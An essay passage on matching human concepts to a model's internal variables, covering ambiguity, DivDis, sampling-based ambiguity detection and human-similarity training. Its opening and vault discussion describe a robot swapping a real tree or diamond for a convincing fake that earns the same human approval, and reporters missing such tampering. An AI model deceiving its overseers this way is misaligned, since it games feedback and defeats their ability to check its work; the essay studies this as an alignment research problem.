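The best reply is that models have to predict more than people's opinions. A papier-mâché tree won't grow leaves in spring, so distinguishing it from a real tree helps a model that has to predict the garden as well as the gardener's opinions. The essay accepts this possibility, and much of its author's remaining optimism rests on it. But the model would then have both concepts, real trees and things people take for trees, and training would still have to select the right one. Human feedback might not do so, because a robot that replaced a tree with a convincing copy could receive the same approval as if it had kept the real one.

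A third view is that "tree" has no single correct meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* (2008) describes an imaginary factory where workers sort blue eggs, called "bleggs", from red cubes, called "rubes". Nearly all bleggs contain vanadium, and nearly all rubes contain palladium. If a blue egg turns out to contain palladium, there is no further fact about whether it is really a blegg. A factory sorting for metal should put it with the rubes, while someone who wants blue decorations should put it with the bleggs.

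The same reasoning applies to minks. A farmer protecting chickens has good reason to count minks as weasels, because they kill chickens too, while a zoo with separate enclosures for the two animals has good reason not to. *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly argues, against Wentworth's hypothesis, that abstractions depend on the observer. Even in the box of balls, total energy is a poor summary for someone who needs to track one ball.

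Boundaries still aren't a matter of taste. Zack M. Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that some categories support better predictions than others, whatever people would like to call things. Once the farmer has explained what the category is for, including rabbits in it would be a mistake. The purpose view seems to me the most useful of the three for "weasel", but it helps less when one label has to serve many purposes. A chatbot developer's definition of "harmful", for example, has to work for novelists, nurses and locksmiths.

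### Can clear examples settle the unclear ones?

Ontology identification is the task of matching human concepts to a model's variables. An automated method would take a finite set of examples that people can label with certainty and return a reporter that also works on new cases. One argument against such a method starts from the assumption that it exists and guarantees that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the original set.

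The developer could then add the new case to the set, train another predictor and run the method again. If a suitable predictor were always available, the developer could keep adding cases until the reporters together answered every case correctly. The argument is that a few clear examples can't be expected to achieve this, because some new cases require people to reconsider the concept.

If a robot surgeon turned a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would all look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. The same change would not harm a diamond. To extend "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly to these cases, a method would need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, which the original labels did not contain.

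Critics of the argument reply that a concept doesn't have to settle every case. A reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirror-image dog and still be right about many cases that have definite answers but people can't check, such as a swapped diamond. Defenders respond that recognising when to answer "unclear" also requires knowing what people value. They have not produced a formal proof of impossibility.

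A simpler piece of reasoning shows where the missing information could come from. Let $V$ be the set of rules that the developers still consider possible after seeing the labels. If the reporter must never wrongly answer "yes", whichever of these rules they meant, it can answer "yes" only for cases in

$$\bigcap_{h \in V} \{x : h(x) = \text{yes}\} ,$$

which are the cases where every remaining rule gives "yes".

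If the remaining rules are "kayak" and "narrow boat with a paddler in it", the reporter can answer "yes" for a kayak with a paddler, but it can't answer for an empty one. Repeating the method makes no progress unless something new removes a rule, such as a person's answer about the empty kayak or an assumption about which of a predictor's variables to trust. The argument above implicitly depends on such an assumption wherever it takes a suitable predictor to be available.

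### Asking a person to choose

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, present DivDis, a method that searches for pictures like the empty kayak. In their example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could learn either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. All the heads must fit the labels but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set of pictures, where some cows may stand on sand. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

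The loss has three parts:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{labels}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i) .$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy for each head $f_i$. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. The third, $R$, discourages a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same answer. The two $\lambda$s are weights. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could reverse all of another head's answers while relying on the same feature. The mutual information would then be high, since each head's answers could be predicted perfectly from the other's.

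Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. They kept only the training pictures in which bird and background matched, so the background predicted every label. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Two networks with separate training | 34.8% |
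| The same, with a few new labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between the two separate networks barely helped, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis needed few labels because its heads had learned different things. With four labels, it did better than two other methods did with 128.

The results were weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where DivDis scored 55.0% on the hardest group. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned using extra labels that identified the groups, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis is therefore most attractive when nobody has recorded the misleading feature.

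A person can sometimes choose between heads without labelling any new pictures. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a vehicle, and either could be used to predict the label. A visualisation showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels referred to vehicles could pick the right head from a single training picture.

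DivDis can remove an ambiguity if the candidate meanings disagree on pictures the developer already has and somebody knows the right answer. Suppose a zoo's training set contains weasels and rabbits but no minks. The broad and narrow meanings of "weasel" both fit the labels, and the zoo could choose between them by labelling one mink. But if the set contains minks and a random 60% of them are labelled "weasel", predicting 60% for every mink gives the lowest loss, so nothing in the method favours learning the two meanings as separate heads. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

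In the vault example, however, the translator and the simulator disagree when a fake fools people, so a person labelling those scenarios would choose the simulator's answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. They warn that the reasoning behind this fails if training rewards the reporters for being different. DivDis does reward its heads for differing, so one might report tampering merely because another did not.

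Stuart Armstrong's work on "concept extrapolation" has a similar aim to DivDis. A system would find the different ways a concept could extend to a new situation and ask people for guidance when those extensions conflict. Shamsi and colleagues also keep several versions of a classifier as it adapts to unfamiliar images, but they average the answers instead of asking anyone to choose. Their method improved accuracy by roughly 1% to 4%. Averaging is reasonable when every picture has a right answer, but an average of "kayak" and "narrow boat with a paddler in it" is probably not a concept anyone intended.

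### When every answer agrees

An easier way to look for ambiguity is to give a language model the same request several times. If the request has two reasonable readings, one would expect some answers to follow each. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this on programming tasks in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. One task asks for a function that finds the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

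The main experiment used 378 beginner-level tasks from the MBPP collection, in versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Three models from 2025 wrote up to 25 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis then ran the programs on test inputs to see whether they behaved differently. The table shows the share of ambiguous tasks on which all of a model's programs behaved the same way.

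| Model | 5 programs | 10 programs | 25 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.4% | 50.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 73.0% | 23.8% |

When the models wrote ten programs per task, they settled on a single wrong behaviour in 23% to 55% of cases across the three kinds of altered task, compared with 10% or 11% on the original tasks. Altering the descriptions did make the programs more inconsistent on average, so disagreement is still a useful warning that a request is unclear, but agreement is poor evidence that it is clear.

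Ten programs can also all match even when the model sometimes follows another reading. If it had a 26% chance of following that reading each time, all ten programs would miss it about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Richter and Papadakis calculate that detecting a reading with a 1% chance just as reliably would take about 300 programs per task, at a cost of more than \$391 for the whole set with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 matching programs would only show that the model rarely follows the other reading, which the person who wrote the request might still have meant.

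Clarifying questions have the same weakness if they depend on disagreement among a model's own programs. In one simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs differed, and another model played the user and answered. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below the roughly 76% it achieved on the original tasks. Because the questions came from differences among the programs, a reading that none of them followed was unlikely to come up.

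"Wrong" in this study means failing the original tests, so a program that followed a reasonable reading could still count as wrong. That makes the models look less competent than they were. Agreement is still an unreliable sign of clarity, since a user who meant something else would have received no warning. On a set of competition problems whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, altering the text hardly changed how often the models settled on one wrong behaviour. Richter and Papadakis suggest that such examples partly make up for an unclear description.

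More capable models may reveal more of the ambiguity. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that they tend to give more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question, and proposes treating ambiguity as dependent on both the model and the question. But repeated sampling can reveal only readings to which the model already gives some probability, so it can miss the intended concept, as the two separately trained networks did on Waterbirds.

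### Using what people know about categories

A label gives no information about how its category relates to the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a way to add some of that information. People and models picked the odd one out of three pictures. From pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people picked the starfish, while most vision models picked the cat because they relied more on features such as texture and background colour.

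Cognitive scientists had collected millions of human choices of this kind, but the choices covered only a few thousand pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures would memorise them and lose some of its other skills. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on to an existing network to imitate the human choices. They used the combined model to make millions of new choices about a million other pictures. They called this dataset AligNet and trained other networks on it.

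In the retrained networks, the representations of two dogs moved closer together, while those of an owl and a truck moved further apart. The networks' choices matched people's substantially more often. The networks also got better at learning a category from one picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of images. Their uncertainty was higher on choices that took people longer, which suggests they had learned something about which comparisons are difficult.

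This could help with the cows and camels. If a network represents a cow on sand as more like other cows than like other pictures of sand, it is more likely to learn to classify by the animal than by the background. But similarity doesn't determine where a category ends. Even if everyone agreed that a mink is more like a weasel than a rabbit is, both meanings of "weasel" would fit that judgement. People also disagree about some comparisons, such as one between lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle.

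The human choices also came from looking at pictures, so they can't help a network recognise a fake that looks real. In AligNet, a model made the choices, so any mistake it learned from the original few thousand pictures could spread to every network trained on its choices.

Abstraction Alignment, which Angie Boggust and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks a trained model by comparing its uncertainty with a hierarchy of categories that people have written down. Suppose one model gives a picture 50% for "mink", 40% for "polecat" and 10% for "sofa", while another gives 50% for "mink", 40% for "sofa" and 10% for "polecat". Both have the same confidence and entropy. Adding up the probabilities within the weasel family gives 90% for the first model and 60% for the second, so only the second is seriously confusing animals with furniture.

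In evaluations with experts, the method distinguished errors that had looked similar and revealed possible improvements to the human hierarchies. It can show whether a model is unsure about fine distinctions or broad ones, which an ordinary accuracy score does not show. But the comparison depends on the quality of the hierarchy. WordNet, for example, does not record the overlap between "tusker" and "African elephant". If a model often divides its probability between those two classes, the developer should probably correct the hierarchy rather than the model.
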